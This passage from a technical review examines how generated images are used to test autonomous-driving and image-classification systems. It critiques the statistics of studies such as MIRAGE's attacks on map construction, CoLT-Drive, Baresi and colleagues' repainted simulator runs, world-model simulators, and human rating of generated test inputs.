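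The snow edits still appear to have the better precision, which is the share of warnings that precede a real crash: 0.662 against 0.371. But the number of false alarms depends on how many uneventful cases the test includes, and Zhang and colleagues used 480 for the edits and 2,848 for the autoencoder. At a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent, 2,848 cases would produce about 427 false alarms, and the precision of the snow edits would be

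$$\frac{141}{141+427} \approx 0.25$$

which is lower than the autoencoder's.

Adding snow gave warning of only four more crashes than slightly changing the background, so the snow itself probably contributed little. The strength setting also left little room to cover a road with snow, because on the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues the original image still has a weight of about 0.81 after a fifth of the steps. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for how often the snow or the narrower lane actually appeared. More likely, the network's output is already unstable shortly before a crash, so any slight redrawing of the frame shifts it. That instability may be useful as a warning, but it isn't evidence about driving in snow.

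### Searching for scenes that erase a map

Some driving systems map the road as they drive. The network MapTR takes images from six cameras around the car and draws lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings as lines seen from above. The planner uses this map to choose a path. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced MIRAGE, a method that searches for plausible changes to a scene, such as shadows or a wet surface, that cause MapTR to miss lines or draw ones that don't exist.

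MIRAGE encodes each camera image as a latent $z_0$ and adds a small change $\delta$. It then adds noise and runs the last 6 of 20 denoising steps, with a ControlNet that holds the generator to the true road layout. MapTR processes the decoded images. To remove lines, the search mainly reduces its average confidence:

$$\min_{|\delta| \le 0.5}\; \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\max_c\, p_{q,c}(\delta)$$

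Here $Q$ is the number of candidate lines in MapTR, and $p_{q,c}$ is MapTR's confidence score for line $q$ belonging to class $c$. The gradient passes back through MapTR, the decoder and the denoising steps to $\delta$, which MIRAGE updates 30 times. An optional term uses CLIP to steer the change towards "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface".

In 100 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, MIRAGE reduced the average number of detections from 8.14 to 3.44, or by 57.7 per cent. Changing the pixels directly reduced it by 72.0 per cent, but a median filter, which smooths out fine noise, reversed 80.7 per cent of that loss and only 35.7 per cent of the loss from MIRAGE. MIRAGE's effect therefore doesn't come mainly from fine pixel noise. In a separate test, MIRAGE raised the number of detections by 1.88 per scene, while the direct pixel changes lowered it.

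It is less clear that shadows and wet roads caused the lost detections. Detections fell by the same 57.7 per cent whether or not MIRAGE steered towards shadows, and by slightly less when it steered towards wetness. In a trial on three scenes with a much smaller limit on $\delta$, MapTR still lost 45.5 per cent of its detections, apparently 10 of 22. The reported image difference in that trial corresponds to about 2 brightness levels out of 255, too little for a visible shadow. If Wang and colleagues measured that difference from a regenerated frame instead of the photograph, it leaves out whatever the regeneration changed. They don't report how many detections MapTR loses when the generator regenerates a scene with $\delta = 0$, so some of the 57.7 per cent may come from the regeneration.

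After MIRAGE removed lines, a simple planner left the road in 52 per cent of scenes. Wang and colleagues also report that MIRAGE corrupted 96 per cent of planned paths, but this result is less informative because it counts any increase in the planner's path cost. By the same measure, an adversarial patch at the roadside corrupted 87 per cent of paths, although it changed the number of detections by only 1 per cent.

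### Failures on unmodified frames

Wang and colleagues also ran MapTR on 6,008 unmodified samples from nuScenes. It missed at least one boundary or divider in 5,860 of them (97.5 per cent), and missed an average of 2.6 boundaries per sample.

At that base rate, a missed line in an edited scene doesn't show that the edit had an effect, because almost every scene has a missed line before editing. Only a change from the original to the edited version is evidence of an effect, and the drop from 8.14 to 3.44 detections is far too large to dismiss as ordinary misses. But these totals don't separate correct lines from false ones. Some of the detections that disappeared may have been false, and some of the 1.88 added detections, which Wang and colleagues call fictitious, may be real boundaries that MapTR had missed in the original.

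Wang and colleagues point out that most ordinary misses are minor and don't affect the planner. To find more serious ones, they selected 150 of the worst unmodified samples. On these, the planner left the road in up to 28 per cent of cases, depending on the type of failure. They conclude that MIRAGE exposes a real weakness, since the same kinds of failure occur without a generator. The base rate does show that MapTR is fragile, but similar failures can have different causes. MapTR may miss a line in a photograph because a parked car hides it, and in an edited frame because the generator has blurred the paint. To show that shadows are a cause, they would have to compare MapTR's error rates on real frames with and without shadows.

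To test realism, Wang and colleagues used two vision-language models to rate whether a driver could plausibly encounter each scene. InternVL3-8B rated 79.9 per cent of MIRAGE's images as plausible, compared with 96.5 per cent of the clean nuScenes images. For Gemma-4-E4B, the figures were 84.4 and 98.5 per cent. The two models rejected MIRAGE's images about six and ten times as often as the clean ones, although Wang and colleagues describe the two sets as comparable.

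The judges often rejected different images. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.12 to 0.18. With agreement that low, about 70 per cent of MIRAGE's images would pass both judges. Wang and colleagues also didn't ask the judges whether the original labels still matched the edited images. If an edit has erased a divider, MapTR is right to leave it out, even though the original label includes it.

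In the only test on a real road, two people chalked the main shapes of MIRAGE's patterns onto a closed road, and the team filmed it again. With one pattern, MapTR no longer detected the central divider. With the other, it detected a pedestrian crossing and a piece of boundary that didn't exist. This shows that real markings can cause such errors, but there was only one example of each and no comparison with arbitrary chalk marks. The test also didn't cover shadows or rain.

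### Rare objects and acceptable responses

Relations such as "slow down" are too crude for many objects on the road, since a driver should steer around a ladder but can drive over flat cardboard. *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels every edited image with a set of acceptable responses. Each response combines a speed action, such as slowing down, with a steering action, such as moving slightly to the right. A model's answer is correct if it is in the set.

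A commercial image editor, Gemini-3-Pro-Image-Preview, inserted 50 types of object into 29 driving scenes, 15 to 35 metres ahead of the car. Some of the objects look alike but call for different responses, such as a pothole and a dark stain. Each image also has a version without the surrounding vehicles, which brings the total to 3,536 images. Three people labelled the versions that include surrounding vehicles. They chose identical sets of responses for 78.5 per cent of these images and settled the rest by discussion. They disagreed most about road hazards such as potholes and oil spills, where their sets differed for 35.6 per cent of images.

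Five raters judged 250 of the edited images and 75 real photographs of unusual road situations, without knowing which were which. They scored each image from 1 to 5 for realism and for plausibility, and 228 of the edited images (91.2 per cent) had a median of at least 4 on both. The real photographs scored slightly higher, averaging 4.58 against 4.31 for realism and 4.63 against 4.47 for plausibility, and Tang and colleagues don't claim that the two are equivalent. The edited images had all passed six rounds of human review before they were rated, so the ratings don't show how often the editor succeeds at the first attempt.

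Tang and colleagues also tested the models on the 75 real photographs. The table compares four versions of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, by the percentage of acceptable answers. KPA, their own method, adapts the model to driving and is designed to preserve its general knowledge.

| Version | Edited images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.3 | 49.3 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary driving | 32.4 | 30.7 |
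| Fine-tuned model blended with the original | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| KPA | 60.8 | 61.3 |

Each score on real photographs comes from 75 images and has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the close match is partly luck. But both columns show a large drop after ordinary fine-tuning, which the image editor is unlikely to have caused. Across 13 models, the rankings on real photographs and on a matched set of 75 edited images had a correlation of 0.93.

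A high score doesn't prove that a model has understood the object, because every test image contains an inserted object and slowing down is acceptable for many of them. Slowing down was KPA's answer in 84.7 per cent of cases. Its answers were acceptable for 82.5 per cent of people and animals, but for only 22.2 per cent of objects such as ladders and shopping carts, where the car usually has to steer around the obstacle as well as slow down.

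## Closed-loop driving simulation with generated camera images

In a closed-loop test, the driving system's output moves the car, and the next camera image shows the view from the new position. If the system misjudges one frame, the error can therefore affect every later one. NVIDIA gives this as the reason for testing in a simulator in its *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge*, a public competition for driving models.

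Errors can also cancel, as a simplified model shows. Let $y_t$ be the car's distance from the lane centre at step $t$, $e_t$ the steering error added at that step, and $k$ the share of the existing offset that the system corrects:

$$y_{t+1} = (1-k)\,y_t + e_t$$

If an error moves the car 2 cm to the right at each step and the system corrects 5 per cent of the car's offset per step, the car settles 2/0.05 = 40 cm from the centre of the lane. If fog reduces the correction to 1 per cent, the car drifts towards an offset of 2 m and leaves the lane. If the correction stays at 5 per cent but the direction of each 2 cm error is random, the errors mostly cancel and the typical offset is about 6 cm. An open-loop test on frames recorded from the centre of the lane would measure the same 2 cm error in all three cases.

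It is less certain how badly open-loop results predict closed-loop ones. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods on one open-loop and one closed-loop benchmark. The rank correlation between a method's distance from the recorded path and its closed-loop score was −0.36, which the study treats as no correlation. But with only eight methods, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.85 to 0.46, so a strong correlation is still possible. A composite open-loop score that included safety and progress along the route had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score.

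*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a compromise that combines real recordings with synthetic views rendered in advance. Across 83 planners, the method's results correlated strongly with those of closed-loop simulation, and it needed only a sixth as many interactions with the environment.

A full closed loop needs a generator that is fast and consistent from frame to frame. Consistency matters more for the result, because inconsistent images can change how the car steers, while a slow generator only requires the simulator to pause. If the trees look different in every frame, the steering errors they cause may vary and cancel out, whereas a real forest might bias the steering in one direction throughout a bend. Flicker could also cause errors that would not occur on a real road.

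### Repainting a simulator's view

Baresi and colleagues use their edited frames in a closed loop, with the physics simulator Udacity computing the car's motion. At each step, the simulator renders a camera image, a generator edits it, and the driving system computes a steering command from the edited image. The simulator then moves the original car along the original road and checks whether the car has left the lane or hit something, regardless of what the edited image shows.

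The researchers compared three of the editing methods described earlier. Instruction editing used InstructPix2Pix, with a guidance scale of 2 for the image and 10 for the text. Inpainting used Stable Diffusion, and the simulator supplied an exact mask of the road. Inpainting with refinement added a second pass that started from 50 per cent noise and followed the original image's edge map.

The team listed 52 conditions, including weather, seasons, times of day, landscapes, cities and countries. They left out snow and rain because reduced grip could change the correct steering. They used an autoencoder trained on the driving systems' training images to help choose nine conditions for the driving tests, and took worse reconstruction of a condition's images to mean that the condition was less familiar. Sunny, summer and afternoon were the most familiar; autumn, desert and winter were intermediate;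 and dust storm, forest and night were the least.

Diffusion took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image and could draw consecutive frames very differently. Baresi and colleagues therefore used distillation, which trains a small, fast model to imitate a large one. Their small model was a CycleGAN, a GAN that learns to translate images from one set to another and back. They trained one for each combination of condition and method, using 2,000 pairs of a simulator image and its diffusion edit. Because each CycleGAN learns a single condition, similar frames should get similar results.

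The CycleGAN needed 12.3 milliseconds per image. A run of 2,000 steps took 16.0 minutes with repainting and 15.7 without, which is the 2 per cent overhead that Baresi and colleagues report. The percentage is small partly because each simulator step already took nearly half a second.

It also leaves out training time. At the reported average of about four GPU hours per network, the 27 networks for this experiment took over 110 GPU hours to train. Running the diffusion models directly in all 108 test runs would have added about 94 hours. Distillation therefore saved little computing time in this experiment, though later tests could reuse the networks.

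### How many altered roads got past the check

The segmentation check scores each edited image from 0 to 1 for how closely its road matches the original. Baresi and colleagues discarded images that scored below 0.9, a threshold they chose using 150 simulator images of straight roads and bends.

To test the check, they showed people 108 pairs of original and edited images and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction. For each repainting method, the check had accepted 18 of the pairs and rejected 18. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

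| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the edit | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the edit | 16 | 20 |

The paper reports an error rate of 3 per cent, which is the 3 wrongly accepted edits divided by all 87 pairs. But the driving system should receive only accepted images, and 3 of those 51 were wrong, or 5.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 1 to 16 per cent). Of the 23 edits that people considered invalid, the check accepted 3, or 13 per cent. It also rejected 16 of the 64 good edits, which wastes time but doesn't create false failures.

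Participants did not agree on 21 pairs, three of which the check had accepted. If all three were invalid, the error rate among accepted images would be 6 in 54, or 11 per cent. The rate probably differs by method. The check rejected about 48 per cent of all instruction edits, 12 per cent of refined images and less than 1 per cent of inpainted ones, but the study doesn't say which methods produced the three confirmed errors.

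In a run of 2,000 steps, an error rate of 5.9 per cent would mean nearly 120 frames with the wrong road. Neighbouring frames look alike, so these errors would probably come in groups, which could cause the driving system to steer the car off the road. The rate in the driving tests is unknown, because the participants judged images from the diffusion models, while the driving systems were given the CycleGANs' imitations of them.

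### Six hundred failures

The systems under test were four lane-keeping networks: DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and one based on a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other. Each network drove once in every combination of nine conditions and three methods, for 108 runs in total. Collisions and lane departures counted as failures. The table shows failures summed across all four networks.

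| Method | Familiar conditions | Intermediate | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |
| All methods | 69 | 168 | 363 | 600 |

In the simulator's own weather and lighting, the networks failed 31 times. Baresi and colleagues conclude that their method found 20 times as many failures, but they don't say how many runs produced the 31. If each network drove once in each of four built-in conditions, there would have been 16 runs, with an average of 1.9 failures per run. The runs with repainted images averaged 5.6, only about three times as many.

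Many of the 600 failures happened in the same places, so they are not 600 separate weaknesses. For example, with instruction editing in the unfamiliar conditions, DAVE-2 failed 74 times across 33 of the track's 40 sectors.

In the intermediate and unfamiliar conditions, instruction editing made the three convolutional networks steer more smoothly but stray further from the lane centre. Epoch's average distance from the centre more than doubled. Weaker steering corrections, as in the fog example above, would produce this pattern. The vision transformer also strayed further but steered more abruptly.

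Baresi and colleagues then retrained the networks on a mixture of original and repainted images. In the simulator's own conditions, failures fell by 35.2 per cent on average, and by 81.7 per cent in one foggy case. This suggests that training on the repainted images also helped in conditions that the generator hadn't produced. However, they report no comparison with networks trained for equally long on the original images alone.

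### Why the least realistic images caused the most failures

In a second human study, participants rated the realism of 18 accepted images from each method, along with simulator images and real photographs. Inpainting with refinement scored highest of the three methods. Instruction editing scored lowest but caused 411 of the 600 failures.

Baresi and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Unrealistic images may mislead a driving system even when the road is intact, which would make many of the failures artefacts of image generation. Or instruction editing may have produced conditions further from the training data, in which case the failures could reflect a real inability to generalise. The autoencoder's average reconstruction error for instruction editing rose from 0.074 in familiar conditions to 0.218 in unfamiliar ones, but only from 0.067 to 0.078 for inpainting and from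 0.070 to 0.082 for inpainting with refinement.

These figures allow a rough comparison of the methods at similar distances from the training data. Instruction editing had a reconstruction error of 0.074 in familiar conditions, where it caused 35 failures. In unfamiliar conditions, inpainting had an error of 0.078 and caused 61 failures, while refinement had an error of 0.082 and caused 50. Instruction editing was therefore no worse than the more realistic methods in this comparison, which favours the second explanation. But the evidence is weak, because the autoencoder may reconstruct a badly drawn tree as poorly as an unfamiliar one. Inpainting's failures also rose fivefold while its reconstruction error barely changed, so reconstruction error doesn't capture everything that affects failures.

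Altered roads are another possible cause. Of the three methods, only instruction editing neither masks the road nor follows an edge map, and the check found far more altered roads among its images.

A better test would use a condition that the simulator can render itself. Udacity's simulator can render night, so a tester could compare where each network fails in the built-in night and in the three repainted nights. Failures in the same sectors would suggest a real weakness in the dark. If a network failed only in the instruction-edited night, the images would more likely be the cause. People could also rate the realism of the frames the networks saw, which would show whether less realistic frames cause more failures at the same distance from the training data.

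### Traffic lights and other cars

The lane-keeping tests involved little more than following a road. Baresi and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in CARLA, a city traffic simulator, with the driving system InterFuser. InterFuser uses three cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The researchers repainted the camera images but not the lidar data, and extended the mask and the check to cover vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic lights.

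InterFuser ran no red lights and hit nothing in the original ten scenarios. With repainting, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. If each scenario ran once unedited and once in each of the nine conditions, there were ten original runs and 90 repainted ones. At the repainted rate, ten runs would produce about 2.8 red-light violations and 0.3 collisions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that repainting increases collisions, and somewhat stronger evidence that it increases red-light violations.

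A changed label is a particular risk here because the CycleGAN redraws the whole frame and could change a red light's hue. Inpainting protects the light only in the training images. The segmentation check can confirm that a traffic light is still in the right place, but the class "traffic light" doesn't include its colour. Lidar can't correct the error because it doesn't detect colour either. To confirm the 25 violations, someone would have to look at the lights in the frames that InterFuser received.

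The time overhead was higher than in Udacity. Repainting three larger images took 82 milliseconds and lengthened a controlled run by 20 per cent, from 16.6 to 19.9 minutes. The same run would have taken between two and a half and eight hours with the diffusion models.

### World models that generate the drive

A learned world model uses earlier frames and the car's motion to predict how a scene will look next. It can generate every frame of a drive, so the tester no longer needs a simulator to draw the original view.

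Waymo (2026) built its world model by adapting Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. The adapted model generates both camera and lidar data, and engineers control it with driving actions, scene layouts and written prompts. Waymo describes simulations of tornadoes, flooded streets and an encounter with an elephant. It also uses the model for "what if" questions, such as whether a car that had yielded could safely have gone ahead.

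The British developer Wayve introduced *GAIA-2* (2025), which generates multi-camera videos of British, American and German roads. Its successor, GAIA-3, is meant for evaluating driving systems. James (2025) reports in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that it can create dangerous variations of a scene, change the visual conditions, and show the scene from the cameras of a different vehicle.

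Large world models are slow, so developers often distil them, as Baresi and colleagues did. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large "teacher" simulators and more efficient "student" versions for testing at scale. *ZYT-World* (2026) reduces a teacher's 40 denoising steps to one, so it can generate four frames per second for seven cameras on two GPUs.

Consistency is harder to maintain when the model works from its own earlier frames, because their faults carry over into later ones. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) measured this with FVD, a version of FID for video. Over a 20-second drive, FVD rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. Before extra training with a teacher model that had a longer memory, FVD in the last five seconds was 409.2. A driving system that fails late in such a drive may therefore be reacting to worse images.

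OmniDreams also generates frames in batches. For four cameras, each batch covers 533 milliseconds, and the driving model cannot change its path until the batch ends. At 50 km/h the car travels 7.4 metres in that time. In another of NVIDIA's evaluations, the driving models could replan ten times a second, or every 1.4 metres at that speed. If a pedestrian steps out just after a batch starts, the late reaction may count against the driving model even though the generator caused the delay.

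### How developers validate these models

Waymo's post on its world model gives no figures comparing simulated with real drives. Such a comparison would be difficult for situations that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado, which the model is partly used to simulate. James reports Wayve's claims that early studies found GAIA-3's results close to those of real driving, and that GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests fivefold. The article gives no correlation, error rate or number of drives. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government to validate such models for safety evaluation.

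NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes in 3D, by running four driving models through 501 scenes in each simulator. The models ranked in the same order in both by total collisions and road departures. NVIDIA calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world.

That conclusion is too strong. Three of the four driving models were the same network with four, two and one camera, and almost any working simulator should rank them in that order. The comparison also used reconstructions of real drives, not the drives themselves. NVIDIA argues that the reconstructions are close to reality near the recorded path, and it counted incidents only when the car was within 4 metres of that path.

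This restriction makes NuRec a better reference, but it excludes the situations where a generator is most useful. When a car leaves the recorded path, a reconstruction has to show surfaces that the cameras never captured. NVIDIA found that NuRec's video quality then fell sharply, while OmniDreams' quality stayed much steadier. Steady video quality doesn't show that the driving model would behave as it does on a real road, and the ranking test doesn't show this either because it excludes incidents far from the path.

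The behaviour of other traffic also needs validation. In NVIDIA's separate evaluation of the driving model Alpamayo 1.5, collisions occurred in 6.9 per cent of cases, including 5.3 per cent with rear collisions. If the other cars follow recorded paths, they don't brake when the tested car slows down, so the simulation may have caused some of these collisions. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) instead trains the surrounding vehicles to respond. It compares their relative speeds, accelerations and times to collision with those in recorded traffic, using six-second test drives.

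Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

### When the picture and the physics disagree

A physics simulator stores the position, speed and shape of every object, and registers a collision when two shapes meet. A world model without such a record has only recent images and the network's internal representation of them, so the tester has to infer from the pictures whether the car hit anything. Baresi and colleagues argue that this can produce false failures. Recorded drives contain few collisions or departures from the road, so a model trained on them has few examples of either to learn from.

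The loss also affects objects that go out of view. In a simulator, a parked van keeps its position when the car drives round the block. A world model with limited memory redraws the street on the second visit and may leave out the van. To prevent this, *ZYT-World* adds a separate memory trained on nearly a million pairs of views of the same place from different paths.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping a simulator in the loop. OmniDreams works with AlpaSim, which tracks the vehicles and calculates the physics. For each frame, AlpaSim's state becomes a simple drawing of lane lines and boxes, which OmniDreams turns into a realistic image. Baresi and colleagues use a similar arrangement, but OmniDreams starts from a drawing instead of a finished simulator view, so it has to generate more of the detail.

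The generated image can still show something that is missing from the simulator. One version of OmniDreams can animate an unusual animal that a tester has painted into the first frame, even though the simulator has no box for it. The driving model may brake for the animal, but if it drives on, AlpaSim has no object to register a collision with, and the test can record a pass even though the car drove through the animal.

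Weather creates a similar mismatch, because a prompt for snow changes the images OmniDreams generates but not the tyres' grip, which the tester must change separately in the physics. Baresi and colleagues excluded snow for this reason, though they kept "winter". *ZYT-World* takes the car's movement as an input, so another program must first calculate how the car responds to steering and braking. If that program assumes a dry road, the car won't skid when the generated images show ice.

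Physics simulators have gaps too. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that potholes and brick surfaces strongly affect real driving but that CARLA doesn't simulate them. A tester can discover this from CARLA's documentation or code, but would need recordings of real cars driving over potholes to find out what a world model has learned about them.

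## What human raters say about generated test images

Testers often ask people to check generated images, but the percentages don't all measure the same thing. Raters in Baresi and colleagues' lane-keeping study compared the shapes of two roads, while those for CoLT-Drive scored how real and how plausible a scene looked. The percentages also depend on who the raters are, how the researchers settle disagreements and, potentially most of all, whether the raters see all the images or only the candidate failures.

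### Rating the failures

Suppose a tester generates 10,000 images, and 3 per cent of them are invalid. A classifier seldom gives the expected answer for an image that doesn't show the expected object, so assume it fails on 90 per cent of the invalid images. It fails on only 2 per cent of the valid images.

| | Images | Candidate failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 300 | 270 |
| Valid | 9,700 | 194 |
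| Total | 10,000 | 464 |

Although 97 per cent of the images are valid, 270 of the 464 candidate failures (58 per cent) are not. In general, if a share $q$ of the images is invalid, and the system fails on a share $f$ of the invalid images and a share $r$ of the valid ones, then

$$P(\text{invalid} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{qf}{qf + (1-q)\,r}$$

This share grows as the system under test improves. If its developers halve the error rate on valid images to 1 per cent, candidate failures drop from 464 to 367, and 74 per cent of them are invalid. Halving the real error rate therefore reduces the apparent failure rate by only a fifth.

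Testers have to measure validity among the candidate failures, because it can be much lower there than among all images. For DILLEMA, it was 82.7 per cent among candidate failures and 99.7 per cent among all images. Measuring it this way also saves work, because rating 100 randomly chosen candidate failures would estimate the invalid share to within about 10 percentage points, whereas a random sample of all the images would need about 2,150 to include that many failures. Raters who know that every image was misclassified may start looking for faults, so mixing in some images that the system classified correctly is sensible.

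### A genetic search over latent vectors

Maryam and colleagues had people rate only the failures. They compared an autoencoder, a GAN and Stable Diffusion by running the same genetic algorithm with each. A genetic algorithm keeps the best of a group of candidates, recombines them, randomly changes the results and repeats.

The candidates are latent vectors, the lists of numbers that a generator turns into images. The search starts from the latent vector of a real test image for the autoencoder, and from random noise with a class label or prompt specifying what the image should show for the other two generators. It discards a starting point if the classifier gets the first image wrong, because the aim is to find a small change that turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

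The algorithm makes 25 variants of the starting vector, generates an image from each, and calculates

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} \sigma_i(x)$$

where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the classifier's confidence that image $x$ belongs to class $i$, and $y$ is the expected class. If the classifier gives "pizza" 0.6 and the next most likely class 0.3, the fitness is 0.3. A negative value means that the classifier has chosen a wrong class, so the search looks for low values.

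The algorithm keeps the ten vectors with the lowest fitness and fills the other places with their offspring. It makes each offspring by cutting two parents at a random point, joining the first part of one to the second part of the other, and adding random noise multiplied by a step size $\delta$. If the best fitness hasn't changed since the previous round, $\delta$ doubles. Otherwise, $\delta$ returns to its initial value. The algorithm keeps every number within the range observed for that generator and stops at the first misclassification or after 250 rounds.

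The fitness function doesn't account for what the picture shows, so the search can succeed by turning a 5 into a 6. With Stable Diffusion, only the prompt discourages this, and its effect was probably weak because the search used a low guidance scale.

### How many failures people confirmed

The five tasks were to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers in photographs (SVHN), ten kinds of animals and vehicles in small images (CIFAR-10), and two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas. For each task, every generator received 100 starting points and two initial step sizes, one ten times as large as the other.

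The raters were 364 Mechanical Turk workers, two for each image. They chose the class the image showed or answered that it showed none. For ImageNet, the options were the expected class, the eight classes the tested classifier predicted most often, another real object, and no real object. Each survey included one obvious image to catch careless workers.

The table gives the results for the larger step size. Each cell shows the number of candidate failures, the number that both raters considered valid, and the number of those valid images that kept their label.

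| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

On handwritten digits, the autoencoder produced three times as many confirmed failures as Stable Diffusion, but Stable Diffusion did best on CIFAR-10 and both ImageNet classes. Maryam and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5, a ratio of about seven. They seem to have reported the difference between the counts as a ratio.

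Counting only candidate failures would have given a different ranking. With the smaller step on handwritten digits, Stable Diffusion produced 44 candidate failures, the GAN 8 and the autoencoder 4. Raters confirmed 6, 5 and 2 of these, respectively. Across all tasks and both step sizes, they confirmed 316 of Stable Diffusion's 774 candidate failures, or 41 per cent.

A high validity rate also did not guarantee correct labels. Raters found 94 per cent of Stable Diffusion's teddy-bear failures valid at the larger step size, but only 56 per cent of those valid images still showed a teddy bear. For pizzas, the figure was 86 per cent.

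Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps reduce validity or label preservation in general. But for house numbers generated by Stable Diffusion, the larger step raised the number of candidate failures from 66 to 95 and reduced confirmed failures from 15 to 4. On CIFAR-10, it raised confirmed failures from 29 to 37. Testers would have to check the effect of step size separately for each task.

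The comparison is between available tools more than between types of generator, because Stable Diffusion had already learned from a very large collection of other pictures before Maryam and colleagues fine-tuned it, but they trained the autoencoders only on each task's own data. On ImageNet, the classifier recognised few of the autoencoder's images (14 of 100 teddy bears), so the autoencoder's high confirmation rate there comes from a small, favourable selection.

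Stable Diffusion took one to two seconds per image, while the other generators took at most 21 milliseconds. With the larger step on CIFAR-10, Stable Diffusion needed about 14 rounds of 25 images, or 11 minutes, to find a failure, while the GAN needed about one second. But people had to inspect only 2.4 of Stable Diffusion's candidate failures for each one they confirmed, compared with 14 for the GAN. Which generator costs less overall depends on the price of computing time and of the raters' time.

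### Counting disagreements

When two raters disagree on whether an image is valid, researchers can exclude it or count it as unconfirmed. Maryam and colleagues write that they excluded such images, but they calculated the validity rate as a share of all candidate failures, so a disagreement lowers the rate just as an invalid image would.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) used a similar survey for five older generators but excluded images on which the raters disagreed. For one generator's house numbers, the two raters agreed on 68 of 100 images and considered 52 of those 68 valid. The paper reports this as 77 per cent, but the method of Maryam and colleagues, which divides by all 100 images, would give 52 per cent. Comparing the published rates would therefore make the newer generators look worse than they are.

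I think the lower figure is more useful to a tester. If two people can't agree on whether a picture shows a house number, a classifier's mistake on it is weak evidence of a fault.

Requiring two raters to agree also rejects some good images. Suppose raters judge independently and each recognises a clear image 90 per cent of the time. Two raters will both recognise it only 81 per cent of the time, whereas at least two out of three will recognise it 97 per cent of the time. If each rater wrongly accepts a bad image 10 per cent of the time, a majority of three will accept 2.8 per cent of bad images, compared with 1 per cent when two raters must agree. Real raters tend to struggle with the same images, so adding a third rater helps less than this calculation suggests.

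### What the question reveals

In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two people answered yes or no to "Is this image a valid example of this class?" For handwritten digits, the share of failures they accepted rose from 44 to 80 per cent when the generator used stronger regularization of its latent vectors. These figures combine validity with label preservation, so a tester can't tell from a "no" whether the picture shows a different digit or no digit at all.

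Asking raters to choose a class avoids this problem and gives a new label to an image that has changed from a 5 to a 6. The tester can return the image to the test set with that label, although the image may no longer expose an error.

Raters also see the expected class more easily when it is named, as it was in the ImageNet-D survey. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) asked separately whether an image matched its prompt and whether its quality was good, but it displayed the prompt above the image. Its other precautions are worth copying. Three people judged each image, the majority decided, and the answer buttons stayed hidden briefly to stop raters from clicking through without looking.

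Riccio and Tonella define an image as valid if a human expert can confidently assign it a label from the domain. Their crowd workers chose a label but didn't rate their confidence, so a guess counted as much as a certain answer. Almost anyone has the expertise to label digits and pizzas, but the definition would rule out most crowd workers for chest X-rays.

### Telling generated images from photographs

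None of these questions measures realism. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* by asking website visitors whether each picture was real or AI-generated. By this measure, a generated image is realistic if people can't tell it from a photograph. The experiment collected 749,828 answers from 50,444 participants. Its main phase used 149 photographs and 450 generated images of people, made with 2024 or earlier versions of Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

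Participants correctly identified 76 per cent of the generated images and 74 per cent of the photographs, so they mistook about a quarter of the photographs for generated images. A tester who did not include real photographs for comparison might conclude that images rated "real" 74 per cent of the time were unrealistic, even though photographs scored no higher.

The signs that give a generated image away may also affect the system under test. Kamali and colleagues sort them into five groups:

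| Type of artefact | Example | Share of hard images with it | Share of comments mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Extra or missing fingers | 51.4% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin | 39.0% | 30% |
| Functional | A backpack strap that merges into a jacket | 58.7% | 21% |
| Physical | Shadows that point in different directions | 9.2% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | Swimwear at a funeral | 5.5% | 4% |

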